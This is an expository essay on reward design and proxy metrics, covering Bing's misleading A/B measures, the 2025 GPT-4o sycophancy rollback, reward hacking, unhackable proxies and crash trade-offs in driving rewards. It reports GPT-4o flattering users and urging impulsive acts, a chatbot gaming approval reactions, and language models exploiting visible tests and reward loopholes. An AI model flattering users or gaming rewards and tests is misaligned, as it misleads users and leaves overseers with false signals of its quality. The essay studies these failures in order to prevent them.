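In 2025 three researchers at Boston University proposed a notation for priorities that are less absolute. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, ask the designer to express each goal as a "fulfillment" between 0 for complete failure and 1 for complete success. The system then combines the fulfillments with a power mean:

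$$\mu_p = \left(\frac{f_1^p + f_2^p + \dots + f_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the formula is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the goal with the lowest score. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for two goals is the square root of their product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. If both goals must be met, the designer sets $p$ to 0 or less. To give one goal lower priority, the designer adds an offset $\delta$ that raises its score from $f$ to $(f + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. Improving the other goal then adds more to the combined score until that goal's score catches up with the raised one.

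Suppose that at the support centre, the fulfillment of "save money" falls from 1 with 11 agents to 0 with 16, and the fulfillment of "answer quickly" is the share of calls answered within 20 seconds. The geometric mean of the two is highest with 12 agents. Adding an offset of 0.5 to "save money" raises the best number to 13, but so does having the savings scale reach zero at 20 agents instead of 16, with no offset. The notation has no weights, but the designer still sets part of the trade-off by choosing the scales.

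El Mabsout and colleagues prove that a good overall score guarantees a minimum for every goal. With two goals and an ordinary average, an overall score of 0.5 could mean that one goal has failed completely. With $p = -2$, each goal must have reached at least 0.38. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for an overall score of 0.9, but by its own formula that guarantee is about 0.83.)

They also show how a weighted sum behaves when two goals conflict. In their example, the more effort the system puts into one goal, the less its effort on the other achieves. When the conflict is strongest, the weighted sum is highest if the system fulfils either goal completely and abandons the other. The geometric mean leads to a compromise in which each goal reaches 0.25. A firm that could alternate between the extremes would average 0.5 on each goal, twice as much, so the compromise makes sense only if every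 day has to be acceptable.

Their experiments used simulated machines, not businesses. One was Hopper, a one-legged robot whose standard reward gives a fixed number of points for each moment it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Robots trained without the notation often earned about 1,000 points by standing still. Under the notation, this behaviour scored almost zero because the robot had to move as well as save effort. After 48,000 training steps, robots using the notation averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward, compared with 750 without it. Some of the gain may come from better goals rather than the way the formula combines them, because the new version included forward speed for every limb as a goal. The researchers' algorithm also learned faster than its competitors, but they report that it performed worse after long training.

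### Whether one number can express every preference

A reward function gives the system a single number at each step, and Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis claims that this is enough for any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for the claim to hold. They consider preferences over whole histories of events and over gambles between histories. A suitable reward function exists, they prove, if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

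- **Completeness.** The person can rank any two options or call them equally good. A manager who simply can't compare a wage saving with a customer's distress doesn't meet this condition.
- **Transitivity.** If 14 agents are at least as good as 13, and 13 are at least as good as 12, then 14 are at least as good as 12.
- **Independence.** If 14 agents are better than 13, they are still better when a coin toss might replace either choice with the same third option.
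- **Continuity.** Given a best, a middle and a worst option, there are some odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event.

Minimum standards can break the independence condition. Suppose a manager wants the lowest possible wage bill while answering an expected 80 percent or more of calls within 20 seconds. The manager prefers 14 agents (86 percent) to 13 (76 percent), because 13 would miss the standard. Now suppose a coin toss decides tomorrow's staffing, with 15 agents (92 percent) on heads. If tails means 13 agents, the expected share is 84 percent and the expected wage bill is $420. If tails means 14 agents, the figures are 89 percent and $435. Both gambles meet the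 standard, so the manager now prefers 13 agents on tails for the lower wage bill.

Continuity can fail too. If the standard is exactly the share that 14 agents achieve, the manager ranks 14 agents first, 15 second and 13 last. Even a tiny chance of 13 agents lowers the expected share below the standard, so no gamble between 14 and 13 agents is exactly as good as having 15 agents for certain. Bowling and colleagues give abstract examples of both failures.

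This is compatible with the finding that some price leads to the same 14 agents as the 80 percent standard, because that price works only for a particular call volume and wage, whereas Bowling and colleagues require one reward function to fit the person's preferences in every environment. An engineer can often replace a limit with a price and recalculate the price when conditions change. But this is not enough if the standard applies to the monthly average. The cheapest plan then mixes hours with 13 and 14 agents, and a price can at best make the two staffing levels score the same, which gives the system no reason to mix them in the right proportion.

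Failures of the fifth condition are often easier to repair. Suppose the firm doesn't mind whether its agents address callers formally or informally, as long as the morning and afternoon shifts do the same. If the reward scores each shift separately and makes both consistent policies equally good, at least one inconsistent policy must score at least as high, because the two inconsistent policies combine the same four shift scores as the two consistent ones. As with the count of late deliveries, the engineer can fix this by adding the morning's choice to the state that the system observes in the afternoon. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that ignores history in this way, and provides efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward exists for a given task and, if so, construct it.

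Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) started a related dispute with *Reward is enough*. Their main claim is that a system that maximises a single reward in a rich enough environment could develop the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, but they also write that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover it.

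Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that weighted combinations miss plans such as (4, 4) and that a single number can't express a strict order. Those points are correct, but a system that tracks speed and solved problems separately still needs a rule for choosing between (4, 4) and (10, 0), and that rule will usually produce one number for each plan.

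Their practical arguments are stronger. A firm's priorities are likely to change after it starts using a system. A system that has learned how each policy affects each objective can switch policies as soon as that happens, while one trained only on the total may have to learn again. Separate figures also make it easier to find out what went wrong. An hourly cost of $446 could mean 14 agents and an average wait of 16 seconds, or 11 agents on a quieter day and an average wait of more than a minute.

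## Bing and GPT-4o: measures that rose while the product got worse

At the imaginary support centre, a shorter wait is always better for callers, but Microsoft once judged the progress of its search engine, Bing, by figures that rose when the search results got worse. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, after training it partly on their approval.

### A fault that improved Bing's figures

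Internet companies often use A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with a group that doesn't get it. In one such test at Bing, a bug gave people very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by their standards the bug was a large improvement.

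People who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

Their repair starts from the number of queries Bing receives in a month, which is the part of its market share that Bing can measure in a test. It is the product of three factors:

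$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten Bing sessions a month and search twice per session, for 20,000 queries a month. If bad results make them search 2.2 times per session, the total rises to 22,000. If they later have only nine sessions a month, it drops to 19,800, below the original 20,000.

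Queries per session should therefore fall, as long as people find what they came for, but the figure also falls when people give up. Sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and Bing made this measure a key part of its criterion for judging tests. The number of users can't help to judge a test because the experimenters set the size of each group. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will attract more users in time.

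According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's criterion weighs revenue against several measures of users' experience, because maximizing revenue alone could fill the site with ads. Bing wants revenue to rise, but only if measures such as sessions per user don't fall as a result.

Sessions per user is a better measure than queries, but it is harder to estimate precisely. Running a test for longer usually helps, but not here, because the differences between light and heavy users grow about as fast as the extra data reduces the noise. Bing has to put more people into the test instead, which exposes more people to a possible mistake, and the damage can last. Three months after another bug gave users a really bad experience, their use of Bing had not fully recovered.

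Bing has also made its results worse on purpose. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. So sessions per user eventually fell, revealing the harm that the higher query count had made look like an improvement.

### Thumbs up for flattery

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In an update that April, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

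An invented example shows why an extra signal can matter. Somebody asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. So if approval starts with a weight of zero and two changes each add 0.2, the honest answer would still score higher when each change is tested separately, but the flattering one would score higher when both are applied.

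OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It gives no weights, and the effect of changing weights is less predictable in real language-model training than in this sum.

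The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel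 to discuss the problem.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, to take hands-on testing more seriously and to let volunteers try some models early.

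That last promise is harder to keep than it sounds. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new model every day. Daily return is close to sessions per user, the measure Bing adopted as its repair, so that repair would probably not have stopped the release. People usually notice when a search has failed, but someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may not learn otherwise for months, and has reason to keep returning in the meantime.

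In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic answers rated them more highly and said they were more likely to use the system again. They also felt more certain that they were in the right and were less willing to repair a damaged relationship. Because people only stated their intention to return, the results don't show how often they would have done so.

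OpenAI's spokesperson says return visits show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is often true. In October 2025, after a safer model had failed to connect with users, the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Training on approval can also reinforce behaviour that has nothing to do with flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions from its users. Users tended to give the reaction at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot began saying goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2 percent with moderate training and to 2.8 percent with aggressive training. The paper suggests maximising love reactions only among answers that already score well for helpfulness, instead of adding the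 two scores, as the experiment did.

### When a lost customer counts

A measure can rise at once while the cost arrives later, as customers leave. Whether a system takes that cost into account depends on how far ahead its reward looks. Suppose a search engine with good results earns $10 a month from each user, and 2 percent of its users leave at the end of every month. With bad results it earns $13, as in the Bing experiment, but 6 percent leave. The total revenue for each person who was there at the start is then:

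| Revenue counted over | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10 | $13 |
| 3 months | $29 | $37 |
| 12 months | $108 | $114 |
| 24 months | $192 | $168 |
| No time limit | $500 | $217 |

The bad results don't fall behind until the sixteenth month, so a firm that ran the test for a whole year, far longer than most do, would still make the wrong choice.

A discount factor has a similar effect without a fixed end date. At 0.95 a month, good results are worth $145 and bad ones $121. At 0.8, the bad results are worth more, $52 to $46. The two are equal at just under 0.90, which corresponds to an interest rate of more than 250 percent a year. No normal firm discounts its income that steeply, but an engineer can do it by accident, because the discount factor applies to each step and steps may be short. If the system acts once a day, a factor of 0.99 seems to give the future plenty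 of weight but comes to only 0.74 a month, so the system would choose the bad results. It needs a daily factor above about 0.996 to choose the good ones.

In the training OpenAI describes, the reward signals rate each response. A customer leaving next month affects the reward only if one of those signals predicts it. Raising the discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, can't help if there are no later rewards.

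### What companies know about long-term effects

Companies can rarely wait sixteen months for a result. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and in an earlier survey of 13 organisations, most experiments lasted two weeks or less. These companies therefore rely on a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome.

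*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states the assumption behind using a surrogate: once you know the surrogate's value, knowing which version of the product a person used doesn't help you predict the long-term outcome any better. Bing's query count violates this assumption. Two people may each make 22 queries, one out of curiosity and the other because the results are bad, and the second is more likely to leave.

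Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. *PROXIMA* (2026) also cites 79 percent precision from the Netflix research for decisions to launch a change, so about one in five launches chosen using the early figures would have failed the later test. Overall agreement can still be 95 percent if most changes never qualified for launch.

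Kohavi and colleagues also looked for reversals at Bing and found no experiment in which a clear effect in one direction turned into a clear effect in the other because users got used to a change or tired of it. This is compatible with their bug, because queries and sessions are different measures. A company that cares about sessions next year is usually better off watching sessions this week than queries. Sigerson and colleagues argue more generally that it is often hard to find a better measure than the short-run version of the desired outcome.

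The exceptions the experts named include changes to content quality, such as Bing's bug. Facebook stopped using some of its quality criteria for a random group of users, and the biggest effect came from no longer holding back clickbait and low-quality pages full of ads. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

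Reversals may also be more common than the record suggests. Companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-term evidence about bad changes than about good ones. The experts say systematic public evidence is scarce.

Even a good long-term measure may barely move in a test. Netflix cares about whether subscribers stay, but most changes to its product have very small effects on this. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, therefore combines retention with a more sensitive proxy:

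$$\text{score} = a \times \text{effect on proxy} + (1-a) \times \text{effect on retention}$$

The weight $a$ depends on how closely the proxy has followed retention in past experiments and on how many people take part. With the settings of Chou's simulation, the formula gives the proxy about 93 percent of the weight when each group has 1,000 people and 11 percent when it has 20,000. The proxy's effects are typically ten times as large, so 11 percent is still a lot. The method suits a firm that can observe the outcome it wants but can't measure it precisely. It can't detect harm that appears only after the test ends.

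A surrogate can also stop working once people try to raise it. In an example from one of the experts, a company finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. A learning system rewarded for activity on day 7 will constantly search for tricks like this.

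### Cost per resolved ticket

Many business measures are ratios, which can improve while profit falls, even over a long period. Suppose a service desk receives 80 easy tickets that cost $5 each to resolve and 20 hard ones that cost $30 each. Resolving them all costs $1,000, or $10 a ticket. If the desk ignores the hard ones, it spends $400 on 80 tickets, and the cost per resolved ticket drops to $5. But if each resolved ticket is worth $50 to the firm, ignoring the hard ones reduces profit by $400.

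The desk can lower its average cost by leaving out any ticket that costs more than the average. Some of the remaining tickets then cost more than the new average, so the desk can leave those out too. It scores best by handling only the cheapest kind of ticket.

Minimising the ratio also puts an implied price on each resolved ticket. It leads to the same plan as paying the desk a fixed sum per resolved ticket and subtracting its costs, if that sum is the lowest cost per ticket that any plan can reach, which here is $5. The desk ignores a hard ticket because it costs $30 to resolve and earns $5, however much the firm values resolving it.

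Even if the firm divides by all the tickets received, ignoring the hard ones still cuts the cost per ticket from $10 to $4, so the firm has to include the benefit as well. If each resolved ticket counts as $50 and each ignored one as zero, the average profit per ticket received is $40 when the desk resolves everything and $36 when it ignores the hard cases. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives similar advice for online experiments. It says a company should measure revenue per user, including users who buy nothing, because a change to the product can alter who buys.

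Ratios are also awkward for reinforcement learning because they don't add up over time. Suppose the desk spends $200 on Monday and resolves 40 tickets, then spends $200 on Tuesday and resolves 10. The daily figures are $5 and $20, which average $12.50, but the true cost over both days is $8 a ticket. If the desk postpones ten of Monday's tickets until Tuesday, the daily average falls to $8.33. The true cost is still $8, and ten customers have waited an extra day.

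In the terms of *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024), the usual long-run average reward is a ratio whose denominator grows by 1 at each step. A policy can change how many tickets count as resolved but not how many steps there are in a day. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011) shows how to use fractional linear programming, which optimises one weighted sum divided by another, to find the best policy for a ratio. This requires a model of how the system behaves, which a business may not have.

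*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) proposes a way to train a policy without a hand-designed reward function. The system learns a reward for each step, along with a formula that estimates the overall measure from the total of those rewards. It trains the policy on this estimate for a while, updates the estimate and repeats. In a driving simulator, the method beat the winner of an earlier competition. But it assumes that the overall measure is the right one. If a support desk used it to reduce cost per resolved ticket, it would help the desk avoid hard cases.

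### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A firm could maximise a proxy without this risk if the proxy were what *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward. Such a proxy may give two policies the same score when one is better, but it must never score the worse one higher.

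Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the robot never scores higher for a plan its owner likes less, even though the kitchen is missing. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe only if together they are worth no more than any single room still in the reward.

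But this only works if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can also decide by tossing a coin, the proxy becomes hackable, because it can give a higher score to behavior the owner values less. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can choose from all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly the best by the proxy, or to policies that hardly ever act at random, doesn't help. But for a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A company that compares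 five finished versions of a product may therefore have a safe measure for choosing between them, but that measure can become unsafe when the company uses it to train a sixth.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it ranks wrongly are ones that no system would ever find in training. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the available policies or how hard the system optimises, and should test what the system has learned before using it.

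*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a business needs to know. It starts with a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under an existing policy, such as the current version of a product. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the existing policy. Bing's query count would probably be hackable even by this definition. People who like a search engine may well search more in normal use, but the way to get the most queries from them is to never quite give them the answer.

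## Driving software: reading the trade-offs hidden in a written reward function

Microsoft found out what Bing's measures favoured when a bug reached real users. An engineer with a written reward function can often find this out before training, by comparing the total points for a good outcome and a bad one. Driving software is a good place to try this. A taxi or delivery service has to trade journey times against fuel, comfort and crashes, and researchers have published many reward functions that put numbers on those trade-offs.

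### Eight checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training driving software with reinforcement learning. They studied ten of them in depth and wrote to the authors for details that the papers left out. Their eight checks ask the following:

1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? At least 13 of the 19 rewards do, for example by deducting points for leaving the middle of the lane.
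2. Does the reward rank two trips as people would? Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test, seven rank a crash above staying parked.
3. How much risk does the reward accept? All nine accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes.
4. Has the trained system found a loophole? The reviewers saw no disastrous ones, perhaps because the designers had already tuned them away. But one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the best racing line.
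5. Is anything missing? A reward for progress with no term for comfort can produce violent acceleration and braking.
6. Does anything count twice? A penalty for collisions and another for repair bills both charge for the same dent.
7. Did the designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaved well? All eight teams that described their process had done so.
8. Does the publication give the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a trip? Only one of the ten did.

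Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward itself has a fault. The others only give a warning.

### A crash compared with staying parked

The second check needs two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, but seven of the nine rewards give it the higher score. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

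The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which according to Knox and colleagues runs from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore loses at most 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. Straying completely into the other lane loses 2 points, 100,000 times as much. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car on a one-kilometre route would score 1,003 for finishing, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

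This reward still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the second half. But it gives the system no incentive to stay parked when it can't drive safely. The tiny weight would make more sense if damage came in very large units, so this may be the same kind of slip as recording the support centre's waits in seconds.

### Finding the accepted crash risk

The two rewards that rank the trips correctly could still allow far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with a gamble between finishing the trip and crashing. The reward's indifference point is the crash risk at which the two options score the same.

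Suppose a finished trip scores +10, a crash −10 and staying parked 0. If the risk of a crash is $q$, driving scores on average

$$10 \times (1-q) - 10 \times q = 10 - 20q$$

This equals zero when $q$ is 0.5, so the reward favours driving at any crash risk below 50 percent. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, a car at the indifference point completes one trip per crash and half of another, which comes to one crash every 15 km. For any three scores, the accepted risk is

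$$q = \frac{\text{finished} - \text{parked}}{\text{finished} - \text{crashed}}$$

For a designer who wants to accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips, the crash has to score −99,990 instead of −10.

One of the two published rewards that pass the second check is for crossing an intersection. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a finished crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out −1 and a crash −10.1. The accepted risk is 1.8/10.9, or about one crash in six attempts. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is a crash every 0.11 km. The other reward, for driving through crowds, scores about −31 for finishing, −120 for staying put and −2,342 for crashing. It accepts one crash in 26 attempts, or one every 1.02 km. (The paper prints −516 for this crash, but its final result follows from −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

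For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often Americans have crashes that the police record. They put a drunk 16- or 17-year-old at roughly one crash every 2,000 km, assuming that drinking multiplies the risk by 37 from a sober teenager's rate of about one every 75,000 km. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the stricter of the two rewards. To hold a car to the drunk teenager's crash rate, the intersection reward would need a crash penalty of around 180,000 points instead of 10.

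These figures rest on guesses about routes and speeds, and police records miss many minor collisions. Knox and colleagues also ignore discounting, although nearly all the systems used it in training. But better guesses are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

If the crash penalty stays low, dangerous driving still counts as acceptable after training has finished. A designer might defend a low penalty as a way to get training started, because a beginner that loses 180,000 points for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they suggest starting with a system that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves.

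The same test works wherever a system can choose a safe default. Suppose a refund assistant earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for passing the case to a person. It scores best by deciding cases where its risk of error is below 25 percent and passing on the rest. A manager may find it easier to judge whether that 25 percent threshold is right than whether the penalty should be 3 points.

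### Rewarding a way of driving

Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passenger arrives. By then the system may have taken thousands of small actions, and it is hard to identify which of them helped. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a good result, which is called reward shaping. Published examples include points for overtaking and deductions for changing lanes.

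Deducting points for a lane change discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage it from accelerating out of danger, but fuel is a real cost, and at its correct weight it would hardly ever matter next to a collision. Giving up some of one real objective for more of another may leave the business better off, but giving up safety for a better lane position does not, because lane position has no value to the business in itself.

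In an early experiment that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it earned points for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. When the system moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

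$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. Suppose a taxi is 3 km from its destination and can drive 1 km per step. Its potential is minus the remaining distance, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Behaviour | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight there | 1.2, then 1.1, then 1.0 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0.3 forever | 3 |
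| Drive 1 km forward and back, repeatedly | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, −0.7, … | 3 |

The totals are equal because the potential gained at each step cancels out at the next, leaving only the potential of the starting point, so the extra reward can't change which behaviour is best. It can still speed up learning, because the taxi earns 1.2 for a first step in the right direction and only 0.3 for standing still.

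If the designer instead gives 1 point for each kilometre closer and deducts nothing for driving away, driving straight to the destination earns a total of 2.71, while driving back and forth earns 5.26. A large enough reward for arriving would outweigh the difference, but the designer would have to choose the right size. Only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when designers don't know how the environment works.

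The guarantee covers only the extra reward. If the original reward penalises wrecking a car as much as it rewards 0.02 millimetres of progress, shaping leaves that trade-off unchanged. Applying the guarantee also requires knowing which part of the reward is the original. Knox and colleagues studied ten publications in depth. Eight used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true reward.

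### Pricing a journey in money

Results can also be hard to score. One obvious measure of progress, the share of the route covered, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They add that the value of a partial trip depends on why the passenger is travelling, since someone fetching urgent medicine loses more when a trip ends early than someone buying a snack.

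They suggest combining such different results by expressing them all in money. This is easier than it sounds for some of them. For example, the US Department of Transportation already uses a "value of statistical life", $11.6 million in 2020, to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death.

Suppose a crash costs $20,000 in damage and kills somebody one time in 200. The risk of death adds $58,000, so the crash costs $78,000. If a finished 10 km trip is worth $5 and staying parked is worth nothing, driving scores higher than staying parked only if the car crashes less than once in about 15,600 trips, or 156,000 km. These prices are invented and leave out injuries, but they already set a stricter standard than any of the nine published rewards. Managers can also debate them more easily, because a repair bill is easier to judge than a weight of 0.00002.

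### Flawed rewards and more capable systems

A flawed reward may cause no trouble until a more capable system learns from it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to Covid, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward and scored the results with a separate true reward. For five of the nine, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the score dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

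In one traffic task, the system controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward included everyone's journey time, but the flawed one used average speed instead. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose ten cars all travel at 80 km/h if the tenth one merges. If it stops, the other nine can drive at 100 km/h and the average rises to 90, although the stopped car never finishes its journey.

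Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight. Larger networks did worse on only one of these four, a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly. With the video game's reward, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. The other five rewards used a wrong measure, left one out or covered only part of the road, and four of them did harm. Wrong weights may generally be safer than wrong measures, though nine hand-made examples can't establish this. One plausible reason is that a weight can be quite wrong before it changes the plan. At the support centre, for example, every price between $0.97 and $2.16 a minute leads to the same 14 agents.

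Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as developers used larger models. Later experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *SpecBench* (2026), models write software and can see some of the tests it must pass. Strong and weak models both do well on the visible tests, but weak ones do much worse on hidden tests of the same specification. The gap between visible and hidden test scores shrinks as models become more capable, though even the strongest still have one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite pattern in its coding tasks, where visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

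*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared model size with reward quality. Even at 32 billion parameters, a reward based only on outcomes made results worse on average. A reward that took the answer into account improved results on average at every size, but the hacking rate was still 11.9 percent in the best case.

How a model is trained may matter more than its size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by further reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, calls this comparison suggestive but says the tests differ too much to infer any general effect of size. The results may be mixed because a larger language model understands better what people want, while more training on a flawed reward teaches it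 to pursue something else. Pan and colleagues' networks learned only from the flawed reward, so greater size gave them no such understanding.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Knox and colleagues' second check gives a yes or no for each pair of trips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of behaviours, and the reward function ranks the same set by their returns. If neither ranking has ties, the score is

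$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, earns 4 on average. The reward function therefore ranks this option above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

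The score counts every pair equally, even though this disagreement is the dangerous one. It also depends on which behaviours the person ranks. If the person leaves out the gamble, the reward puts the other three options in the right order and scores a perfect 1, even though the indifference test shows that it makes a crash in one trip out of six acceptable. Businesses that use the score should therefore include some risky plans in the ranking.

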